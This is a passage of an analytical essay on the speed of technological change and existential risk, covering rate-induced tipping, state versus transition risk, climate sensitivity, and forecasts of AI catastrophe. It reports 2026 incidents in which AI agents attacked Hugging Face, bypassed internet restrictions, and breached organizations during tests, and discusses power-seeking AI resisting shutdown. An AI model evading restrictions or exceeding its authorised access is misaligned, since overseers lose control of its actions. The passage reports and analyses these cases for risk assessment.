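Speed reduces the safety margin well before it reaches the critical rate. With μ = 1, the distance between the resting point and the danger line is 2 when λ is constant. It shrinks to 1 when r is 0.75 and to 0.2 when r is 0.99. At that distance, a small shock could push the system across the line. The critical rate is also lower for a system that has already been disturbed. If y starts at 0.8, the system escapes at any rate above 0.36.

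How long the fast change lasts matters too. If r is 1.1 and the system starts at rest, y takes about 8 units of time to reach 1, the danger line when λ is constant. If λ stops rising before then, the system recovers. A total rise in λ of less than 2 is safe at any speed, because it cannot raise y to 1. Exceeding the critical rate is therefore not enough to show that the system will tip.

Ashwin and colleagues also give a simpler rule that connects this model to response times. A system lags behind its moving resting point by roughly the speed of the change multiplied by its own recovery time, and it tips if the lag becomes too large. But this rule can badly overestimate the speed a system can withstand. In the model above, it gives a critical rate of 4μ instead of μ, because the pull back towards the resting point weakens as the system falls further behind. A society that has coped with small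 delays could similarly overestimate its ability to cope with large ones.

### The Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation, or AMOC, may be one of these systems. In a climate model, Van Westen and colleagues roughly quadrupled carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level at three different speeds. At 0.5 parts per million a year, the rise took 1,750 years, and the circulation was still strong at the end, when the world had warmed by 5.5°C. At 2.5 and 5 parts per million a year, the circulation began to collapse at about 2°C of warming. The actual rise averaged 2.6 parts per million a year between 2015 and 2025.

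The Atlantic overturning circulation depends on dense surface water sinking in the North Atlantic. Warming makes this water lighter. If the warming is slow, the deeper water becomes lighter at about the same rate, so the surface water can still sink. Evaporation also leaves the Atlantic saltier, and less sea ice melts into it, which helps keep the surface water dense. If the warming is fast, the surface water becomes lighter much sooner than the deep water and stops sinking. The current then carries less salt northward, which weakens it further.

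The model probably makes the circulation too stable, so the researchers applied a large correction. They added fresh water to the North Atlantic, about nine tenths of the amount that would cause a collapse without any warming. Under a mid-range emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed with this correction but recovered with a smaller one. Jenny Mecking of Britain's National Oceanography Centre, who had no part in the study, said in Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat* that the study was not enough to establish a safe rate. The article also says the circulation collapsed at 5.5°C in the slow simulation, but in the study it stayed stable.

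Van Westen and colleagues suggest a critical warming rate of 0.29°C a decade, which is within the projected range. They calculated it by assuming that warming rises from 1.5°C now to 2.5°C in 2060, when other models indicate that a collapse could begin. This gives a rate at which a collapse might happen, not the lowest such rate. Their own simulations show only that the limit for this corrected model is between 0.5 and 2.5 parts per million of carbon dioxide a year. Even so, the result means that a probability attached to "2°C of warming" is incomplete without the speed of the warming.

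Living populations can also fail to keep up with rapid change. *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (Hennessy, Popović and Sattar, 2026) models predators and prey in a shrinking habitat. The two species can coexist at every habitat size studied. But predator numbers adjust slowly, so if the habitat shrinks too fast, too many predators remain for the number of prey the habitat can support. The prey then fall below the number they need to reproduce successfully, and both species die out. The minimum rate of shrinkage that causes extinction is lower when the populations start closer to an ordinary tipping point.

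Real systems may not have a single critical rate. When a system already fluctuates chaotically, the same speed of change can tip it on some occasions but not others, so *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) recommends a range of tipping probabilities. The uncertainty is greater for societies because people can see a change coming and change how they respond. Rate-induced tipping is a reason to ask whether a legal system or a labour market could fall behind, but it does not give the speed at which that would happen.

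### Why faster can be safer

Although falling behind is a reason to slow down, a state risk is a reason to hurry, because it grows with time. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, so it is better to build a defence sooner. A transition risk gives no general reason to prefer an early or late transition, or a short or long one. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the distinction between state and transition risk appears to come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

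EA Forum associates state risks mainly with nature and transition risks with human activity, and infers that most existential risk comes from transitions. That inference is hasty because some human-made dangers, such as nuclear arsenals, are also state risks.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell worked out what speed does to state risk. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. If technology advances at speed v, it takes a time of dA/v to cross a small step dA. Adding up the hazard over all the steps gives the cumulative risk:

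H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A)/v] dA

Doubling the speed at every level halves the time spent at each one, and so halves H. This holds even if the next level is more dangerous than the current one, provided people would have reached it anyway.

An example with assumed numbers shows why this can look wrong to the people living through it. Today's technology has a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and would last another century at the present pace. The next level has a hazard rate of 0.4% a year and would also last a century, after which the danger ends. Doubling the pace would halve both periods.

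| | Chance of catastrophe in the next century | Chance of catastrophe ever |
|---|---:|---:|
| Present pace | 9.5% | 39.3% |
| Double the pace | 22.1% | 22.1% |

Acceleration more than doubles the risk over the next century, because the dangerous level arrives sooner, but it cuts the total risk by almost half. Analysts could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether acceleration is dangerous, depending on whether they consider risks only up to 2126 or over the whole future.

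The formula also implies that if technology stops at a level where the hazard is above zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen. Aschenbrenner and Trammell imagine sending the world back to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

Faster progress improves the chance of long-term survival only if the hazard rate eventually falls close enough to zero. Otherwise the cumulative risk is infinite at any speed. Aschenbrenner and Trammell give an economic reason to expect the rate to fall: as people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their welfare and their lives become more valuable to them, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate would then rise at first, while people are too poor to make large sacrifices, and fall later. In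 their model, this makes long-term survival possible only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough.

They illustrate the result with a simulation in which the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, giving humanity about a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden leap of ten years in technology would remove the next ten years of hazard, about 1.1% in total, and raise the survival chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If the leap itself carried a 1.1% risk of catastrophe, that risk would cancel the gain. They chose the figures partly to make the pattern clear, so this is not a forecast.

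The result depends on technology and safety moving forward together. Aschenbrenner and Trammell show what can happen when they do not. In their counterexample, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that improves with the calendar, however fast technology moves:

hazard rate = A × (1 + t)⁻²

If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. A law that takes 24 months regardless of what happens in the laboratories is close to this second kind of safety.

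Aschenbrenner and Trammell also assume that a planner chooses the best safety policy, given how much people value the future. They point out that a bad enough policy could reverse their result, and cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from the best. They add that the result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from reaching strict regulation sooner. The result therefore does not support faster AI development without regulation.

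### When haste is the danger

For transition risk, Aschenbrenner and Trammell let the hazard rate depend on the speed of development, raised to a power called ζ (zeta). With policy fixed, the hazard rate is proportional to v^ζ. Faster development also shortens the time needed to cover the same ground, which divides the total by v. The cumulative risk of a given amount of progress is therefore proportional to v^(ζ−1):

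| ζ | Risk of the same progress at double the speed |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% of the original |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 141% |
| 2 | 200% |

Moving faster is safer when ζ is below 1, makes no difference when ζ is exactly 1, and is more dangerous when ζ is above 1. Pure state risk is the case where ζ is 0. As the table shows, haste can raise the danger in each year and still lower it overall. When ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed makes each year about 41% more dangerous but halves the number of years needed, so the overall danger falls.

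The value of ζ depends on whether dangerous experiments become more or less risky when they are run closer together. If each has its own fixed chance of disaster, ζ is 1, because ten experiments carry the same total risk whether they are run over one year or ten. It is above 1 if running several at once overwhelms inspectors or leaves no time to learn from one before starting the next. It may be below 1 if one safeguard covers them all, such as wastewater monitoring that can detect an outbreak from any laboratory.

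Good policy can make faster progress safer even when ζ is above 1, because people take more precautions when the danger is greater. In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model, once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, the break-even value for a brief acceleration rises from 1 to:

1 + β/(γ − 1)

β measures how strongly those sacrifices reduce the hazard, and γ, which is above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. They warn that the model probably exaggerates this effect because it treats every safeguard like wastewater monitoring, which costs the same however many experiments it covers, whereas safety equipment has to be bought for each laboratory.

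The value of ζ can also change with speed. An inspectorate with spare staff may be able to handle twice as many experiments, but an overstretched one may miss serious faults. Rate-induced tipping is an extreme example. Below the critical rate, going faster adds little risk, but slightly exceeding it can cause a collapse. A value of ζ that fits the past may therefore be too low if change becomes much faster.

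### The safest speed

A real transition can involve both kinds of risk. People face a state risk until the transition is complete, and the transition itself is more dangerous if they rush it. Let a be the total state risk of making the transition at speed 1, and k the transition risk at the same speed. If ζ is 2, the total risk is:

H = a/v + kv

The first term falls with speed and the second rises. They are equal at v = √(a/k), which is also where the total is lowest. For example, let a be 0.04 and k be 0.01:

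| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.005 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.085 |

The safest speed is 2, but going half or twice as fast raises the total by only a quarter, so an analyst can avoid the worst mistakes without knowing a and k precisely. A speed ten times too high or too low, however, makes the total about five times its minimum. There is a safest speed between the extremes only if ζ is above 1. At 1 or below, the total keeps falling as speed increases.

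This calculation assumes that completing the transition ends the state risk. An AI system that did what people intended might help prevent pandemics and wars, but probably not all of them. If the transition ended only a quarter of the state risk, the rest would continue whatever the speed, so a in the formula would fall from 0.04 to 0.01 and the safest speed would fall from 2 to 1. If the transition ended none of the state risk, there would be no safety reason to hurry. Some transitions also create a lasting new danger, as the invention of nuclear weapons did.

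### Objections to the case for speed

The economist Charles Jones compares technological development to Russian roulette. As Aschenbrenner and Trammell describe his model, each advance carries a fixed risk, so ζ is 1. Ten advances with a 1% risk each leave a 90.4% chance of survival whether people make them in one year or over a century, so going slowly does not reduce the risk. Stopping does, and if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as consumption rises, the model's best policy is to stop at some level of technology because the next advance isn't worth the danger. People who agree with Jones should therefore argue about which technologies to develop rather than how fast.

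The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether a safe period will ever come. According to the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous time, after which the risk will fall to a very low level. Thorstad objects that supporters of the hypothesis have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. Aschenbrenner and Trammell agree that it has had surprisingly little defence for such an important claim, and they offer their economic model to support it. Thorstad criticized the model in an earlier draft, and they think the later version answers his criticism.

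The disagreement matters because without a safe period, the recommendation can reverse. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.01% a year at today's level of technology and 0.1% a year at every later level. A catastrophe would eventually happen either way, but civilization would last 10,000 years on average if technology stopped today and only about 1,000 if it advanced quickly. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy like this. Their reason for expecting a safe period is plausible, but it depends on people spending much more on safety as they grow richer. Countries may not spend more if each hopes that another will pay.

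A further objection is that delaying superintelligent AI may reduce risk far more than it adds. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that such a system would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if someone built it immediately, and that AI safety research would lower this by about one percentage point a year. Using Ord's estimates for nuclear war, environmental damage and natural dangers, he put the added state risk of a year's delay at 0.003%. On these figures, the reduction in risk is about 300 times the increase.

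That conclusion holds even if the estimate of state risk is far too low. If the state risk were 0.1% a year, the hazard rate that Aschenbrenner and Trammell assume for today, a year's delay would still remove ten times as much risk as it added. The estimate of how much risk delay removes is much less reliable, because it depends on guesses about the starting risk and the pace of research. A year's delay would also achieve little if nobody used it for safety research.

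McAleese thinks the risk from other new technologies is the best argument against delay. Ord's estimates imply about an 8% chance that engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, apart from AI and the state risks above, will cause an existential catastrophe this century. A safe superintelligence might prevent that if it came first. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is 0.08% a year, which is far below one percentage point. But the danger might be concentrated in the next few decades, in which case a delay could add much more risk. McAleese would prefer to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, though he recognizes that this would take a lot of cooperation.

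Bostrom also judged the state risks before AI to be low compared with the risk from AI itself, according to *Superintelligence 27*, notes for a reading group on his book. The notes include a counterargument based on the Great Filter, the idea that something prevents almost all life from becoming a civilization visible across space. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, some of the dangers of waiting could be larger than they appear. But the absence of visible aliens is very indirect evidence about those dangers, and the obstacle might equally lie in the distant past.

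### The 2026 calls to pace AI

In 2026 these questions became practical for the AI companies. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

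On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first measure without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment and agreed on the need to pace development (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026).

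OpenAI announced a broader pause later that month, covering most training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, but the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

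Others rejected a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026).

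None of them framed the argument in terms of ζ, but each position needs an assumption about it if the aim is to reduce catastrophic risk:

- **Slow the whole industry.** Amodei's proposal makes sense if ζ is above 1 and AI is already moving faster than the safest speed. It can also make sense at a lower ζ if safeguards improve with time rather than with AI itself, as they do when inspectors need a year to train.
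- **Leave each company to delay its own risky models.** Zuckerberg's position fits a ζ close to 1, where one company's release is no more dangerous because its rivals are releasing models at the same time. It is harder to defend if the companies push each other to cut precautions or if several incidents would overwhelm the people who respond to them.
- **Do not slow down.** On safety grounds, this requires either a ζ of 1 or less, or a state risk so large that even the present pace is too slow. It also requires advanced AI to remove much of that state risk. Someone could oppose a slowdown for the sake of economic growth or national power without assuming any of this, but that would be an argument about benefits, not about the risk of catastrophe.

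Evidence from 2026 gives some support to a ζ above 1. OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during faulty tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Two leading companies were evidently struggling to keep track of what their systems did. But ζ measures whether the same research would have caused fewer such incidents at a slower pace, and these incidents don't show that.

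Analysts could try to estimate ζ by comparing periods of fast and slow progress. If development doubled in speed and serious incidents rose from two a year to six, ζ would be about 1.6, because 2 to the power of 1.6 is about 3. Analysts would have to allow for two other explanations for the rise: the newer systems may have been more dangerous at any speed, and companies may have become better at finding and reporting incidents. They would also have to assume that serious incidents are a fair guide to catastrophes.

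A company that pauses for two weeks and then resumes its old pace faces the same transition risk, only later, unless it uses the time to improve its safeguards. If capabilities double every four months, a two-week pause holds their growth back by about 8%, which does little to help a legislature that needs two years to act. Two weeks may be long enough to repair a faulty barrier around a training system, which is probably the better reason for a short pause. OpenAI's condition for ending its September pause, that it should be confident of having additional safeguards, is therefore more important than the pause's length.

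A pause can increase the risk if a rush follows it. Suppose ζ is 2 and a company plans a year of steady progress at speed 1. If it instead stops for six months and then works at speed 2, it makes the same progress by the end of the year with twice the transition risk. McAleese describes how a delay could lead to a rush. Computer hardware would keep improving during the delay, so more organizations could afford to build a dangerous system afterwards, and they might compete harder. A limit on hardware or an agreement on how fast to resume would reduce that danger.

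Competition can also lead a company to abandon a commitment to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its earlier promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As with the two companies that skipped their tests, each developer may carry on even though all of them would be safer if they stopped together.

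## Estimating how likely each catastrophe is

Published estimates of the risk from AI differ greatly. Ord put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10%. Another estimate for the same period is 0.0005%, one twenty-thousandth as large, according to a comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. An average of the two would be almost exactly half of Ord's figure, however good the reasons for the lower one. An analyst therefore has to ask how people arrived at their numbers.

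Researchers can estimate how likely each catastrophe is from the historical record, models of how one event leads to another, and the judgement of specialists and trained forecasters.

### What the historical record can support

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which is good evidence that the risk of extinction from natural causes is low. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* and concluded that the risk in any one year is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

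A short calculation reproduces both limits. At a hazard rate of h a year, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−200,000h). That chance is about 10% if h is 1 in 87,000, and less than one in a million if h is 1 in 14,000.

The genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, is about ten times as old as our species. Applying the 10% standard to two million years gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. This tighter limit is a less reliable guide to our own prospects, because a genus survives as long as any of its species does, as *Homo* did when the Neanderthals died out.

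People can only look back on a past they survived, which might make the past seem safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this bias is unlikely to affect their limits. The limits are also consistent with how long other mammal species last and how often mass extinctions occur.

None of this limits dangers that our ancestors did not face, whether fast ones such as AI or slow ones such as human-caused warming.

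The record since a technology appeared is usually too short to help estimate its risk. The Soviet Union became the second nuclear-armed state in 1949, and the 77 years since then have passed without a nuclear war between such states. By the same 10% standard, this is evidence only against hazard rates above about 3% a year, and a 3% rate would make nuclear war 95% likely within a century. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than four years without a catastrophe is evidence only against rates above roughly 60% a year, which hardly anyone has proposed.

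Records of past collapses tell us more about states than about civilization. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer and colleagues (2023) analysed how long hundreds of premodern states lasted and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries, then levelled off. They suggest environmental damage, inequality and growing complexity as possible reasons. This gives some support to treating institutional decay as a hazard that builds up over time. But when a state ended, most of its people usually lived on and another state often took over the land, so these results can't be used to estimate how likely civilization is to collapse. There has also only ever been one worldwide civilization to observe.

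The historical rate of the worst disasters depends on how quickly a disaster must kill to count. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimates that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population. Two such disasters in a thousand years is a rate of 0.2% a year, which would give about a 14% chance of another between 2022 and 2100. But both took decades, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament required a catastrophe to kill a tenth of humanity within five years. It is unclear whether any event in recorded history meets that definition, so the observed rate may be zero. Medicine, trade and weapons have also changed so much that neither rate is a very reliable basis for forecasts.

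### Following climate change from emissions to damage

When a type of catastrophe has no historical record, an analyst can estimate its likelihood by modeling its causes. In the February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord divides the estimate of climate risk into three steps: how much carbon people emit, how much warming that carbon causes, and how much damage the warming does.

Climate scientists had long used four standard emissions paths for the century, and many of the direst predictions assumed the highest, RCP 8.5. Ord considered it clear by 2024 that the world was not on that path and was heading somewhere between the two lowest. Most of the existential risk lies in the extreme cases, so this good news matters more for the chance of an existential catastrophe than for the harm people should expect.

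The warming step depends on climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the world eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. Without feedbacks, a doubling would cause about 1.2°C of warming. Extra water vapour and changes in clouds add to that, and their effects are hard to estimate. For about forty years the accepted range was 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave a two-thirds chance that the true value lay within that range, which left about a 1 in 6 chance that it was higher. In its latest assessment, the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C and gave a 95% chance that the value is below 5°C.

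A simple formula shows how the two steps combine. If S is the sensitivity and C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, then:

eventual warming = S × log₂(C/280)

The pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide was about 280 parts per million, and each doubling from that level adds S degrees of warming. The table leaves out other gases and particles, and the full warming takes centuries.

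| Climate sensitivity | At today's 426 ppm | At 560 ppm (one doubling) | At 1,120 ppm (two doublings) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5°C | 0.9°C | 1.5°C | 3°C |
| 2.5°C | 1.5°C | 2.5°C | 5°C |
| 4°C | 2.4°C | 4°C | 8°C |
| 4.5°C | 2.7°C | 4.5°C | 9°C |

An analyst who once had to take seriously 9°C of warming, from two doublings of carbon dioxide at a sensitivity of 4.5°C, might now treat 4°C, from one doubling, as a bad case. Ord points out that lower emissions reduced the danger, at least partly because people acted. The narrower range for sensitivity only improved the estimate, since the climate was never as sensitive as people had feared. It would therefore be a mistake to credit policy with the whole fall in estimated climate risk.

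Work from 2025 and 2026 gives somewhat more reason for concern about warming. *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (Hansen et al., 2025) argues for a climate sensitivity of about 4.5°C, above the IPCC's likely range. The uncertainty is also greater because the land's uptake of carbon has been flat and the Atlantic circulation may be sensitive to the speed of warming.

All of this concerns emissions and warming. Ord described no comparable progress in estimating damage, which is the most uncertain step, as it is for failing ecosystems. Suppose there is a 5% chance of extreme warming. One careful person might estimate a 0.02% chance that such warming would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and another might estimate 20%. Their total risks would then be 0.001% and 1%. Even a precise probability of warming is therefore no substitute for a probability of catastrophe, though people often quote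 it as one.

### A chain of probabilities for AI

AI has no equivalent of climate physics, so modellers write down a series of conditions and estimate each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt. His chain concerns capable AI systems that can make plans and understand their own situation, and it runs to 2070. Hadshar lists the first four steps:

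| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |

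Carlsmith's overall estimate was 5%, so the combined chance of the remaining steps, from great damage to a permanent loss of human control that amounts to an existential catastrophe, must have been about 37%. He later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The chain shows which evidence matters. AI agents have improved a lot since Carlsmith wrote, and companies clearly want to deploy them. But even if the first two steps were certain, the total would rise only from 5% to just under 10%. A much higher estimate requires believing that control is harder, or that a system which does great damage is more likely to go on to take over, than Carlsmith estimated.

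Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can produce an estimate that is far too low. Suppose an analyst considers two scenarios for AI equally likely. In one, control is hard and each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance. In the other, control is easy and each step has a 30% chance. The average chance for each step is 60%, and multiplying six of these averages gives 4.7%. The correct answer is the average of the two scenarios' total probabilities, 53% and 0.07%, which is about 27%. The first calculation is wrong because each step that happens makes it more likely that control is hard. After the first step, the chance of the next is 75%, and by the sixth it is about 90%.

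The chain from collapsing ecosystems to the fall of civilization has the same weakness. If harvests failed across the world for several years, governments would probably have been coping badly already, so they would be more likely to fail at the next step too.

Long chains can also give a figure that is too high, because people hesitate to write down very small numbers. If four steps each have a true chance of 5%, the combined chance is 1 in 160,000. An analyst who writes 20% for each gets 1 in 625, which is 256 times too high. One way to catch both errors is to merge the steps into two or three larger ones, estimate again, and see whether the answer changes.

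A chain also covers only the routes to catastrophe that it describes. Carlsmith's covers systems that seek power against their makers' wishes, but not terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen or a small group that uses obedient machines to seize a country. If the chain's steps are right, the overall chance of a catastrophe from AI must be at least as high as the chain's total.

### Ord's table

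Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* cover both kinds of risk and are the most widely quoted. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and nuclear war. By his estimates, AI is a hundred times as likely as climate change to cause such a catastrophe.

Ord's estimates are one person's considered judgement. Ezra Karger, a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, made this point to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, adding that Ord may know less about each subject than its specialists do. Ord says he usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten. His 1 in 10 for AI could therefore mean about 3% to 30%, and his 1 in 1,000 for climate change about 0.03% to 0.3%, so the ratio between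 them could be as low as 10 or as high as 1,000. Rounding alone would not reverse the ranking, but a mistake about how AI or climate damage works could.

In his 2024 talk, Ord described which way each risk had moved instead of giving new numbers, because none had moved far on such a coarse scale. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. He attributed the rise in nuclear risk to the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace. He called the changes for pandemics and AI mixed.

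Some of his reasons concerning AI have held up poorly. He was reassured that language models, unlike the game-playing systems he had in mind when he wrote the book, are not inherently agents. Companies have since turned them into agents, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He also thought progress might slow near the human level, because the models learn from human writing. He worried that large companies would race each other and push AI laboratories into riskier releases, and that concern has held up better.

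### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected probability estimates from 169 people instead of relying on a single author. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. About half the participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other relevant subjects. The others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate at predicting events such as elections a year or two ahead.

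Karger described four stages of forecasting. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw what other teams had concluded. Participants wrote more than five million words to explain their forecasts.

Forecasters cannot be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. This encourages them to understand opposing views, but it measures how well they predict each other's opinions rather than the future.

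The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left, at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. For AI alone, AI specialists gave 12% and 3%, while superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The table compares the detailed medians with Ord's figures, which run to 2120 and include outcomes that people survive.

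| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, specialists | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | – | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | – | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.01% |
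| Climate change | No forecast | No forecast | No forecast | 0.1% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

Secondhand reports of these numbers need checking. At one point in his interview, Karger gives 6% and 1% as the figures for extinction from AI, but those are the totals for all causes. Hadshar gives counts of 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two counts are probably swapped.

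Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Dividing their median estimate for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests that they gave an AI catastrophe about a 1 in 6 chance of ending in extinction, compared with 1 in 54 for a nuclear one and 1 in 80 for an engineered pathogen. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* explains why extinction is so hard to cause. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Several tournament teams argued that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down remote communities. Others replied that it would need to succeed only once, and that it might attack first to avoid being shut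 down.

### The missing forecast for climate change

The tournament's published forecasts of catastrophe and extinction have no entry for climate change, biodiversity loss or institutional decay, so they cannot settle the comparison between fast and slow risks. Participants forecast how much the world would warm, and the two groups largely agreed, but they did not give a probability that warming would kill a tenth of humanity.

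Subtracting the superforecasters' separate catastrophe forecasts, which add up to about 8%, from their 9.05% forecast for any cause does not give a valid estimate for climate change and everything else. The institute asked about the total as a separate question, and medians from separate questions need not add up, since a different person may be in the middle each time. It also took the pathogen figures from a survey after the tournament. Even if the remaining 1% or so were right, it would cover every unlisted cause and only deaths within five years.

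The tournament produced a forecast for AI but none for climate change, so it doesn't show that AI is more dangerous. A future tournament could make the comparison possible by including the slow dangers and dropping the five-year limit.

### Why specialists and superforecasters disagreed

The two groups agreed on risks with a historical record. Both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. They disagreed most about AI, which had no such record.

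Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much during four months of discussion, even though the organizers paid for persuasive arguments. The researchers think many participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. Participants who were most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried others were.

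Participants' general outlook also affected their estimates. Those who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. A comparison of AI and climate risk should therefore use estimates from the same people, because taking the AI figure from a worried group and the climate figure from a calmer one would mostly measure the difference between the groups.

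Some of the disagreement was about timing. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AI could fully replace human labour by 2070, more than four times what the same people had estimated without that assumption. Their estimate for 2200 was 3%, and specialists gave 6% for 2100 and 7% for 2200. According to Karger, AI specialists also saw a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while superforecasters put the chance at 2% to 3%.

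Rodriguez and Harris asked Karger about a later project that brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views about the risk from AI. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After each person had spent 50 to 100 hours on the project, the two groups had barely moved closer. Yet both expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with probabilities of 88% and 90%. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40% chance of extinction or another disaster that would at least halve the population and greatly reduce well-being, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance.

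Many of the sceptics evidently regard AI as a slower danger, not a small one. Their low figure for this century depends on society having more time to respond. Over a longer period, they would have less reason to rank AI far below slow risks such as climate change.

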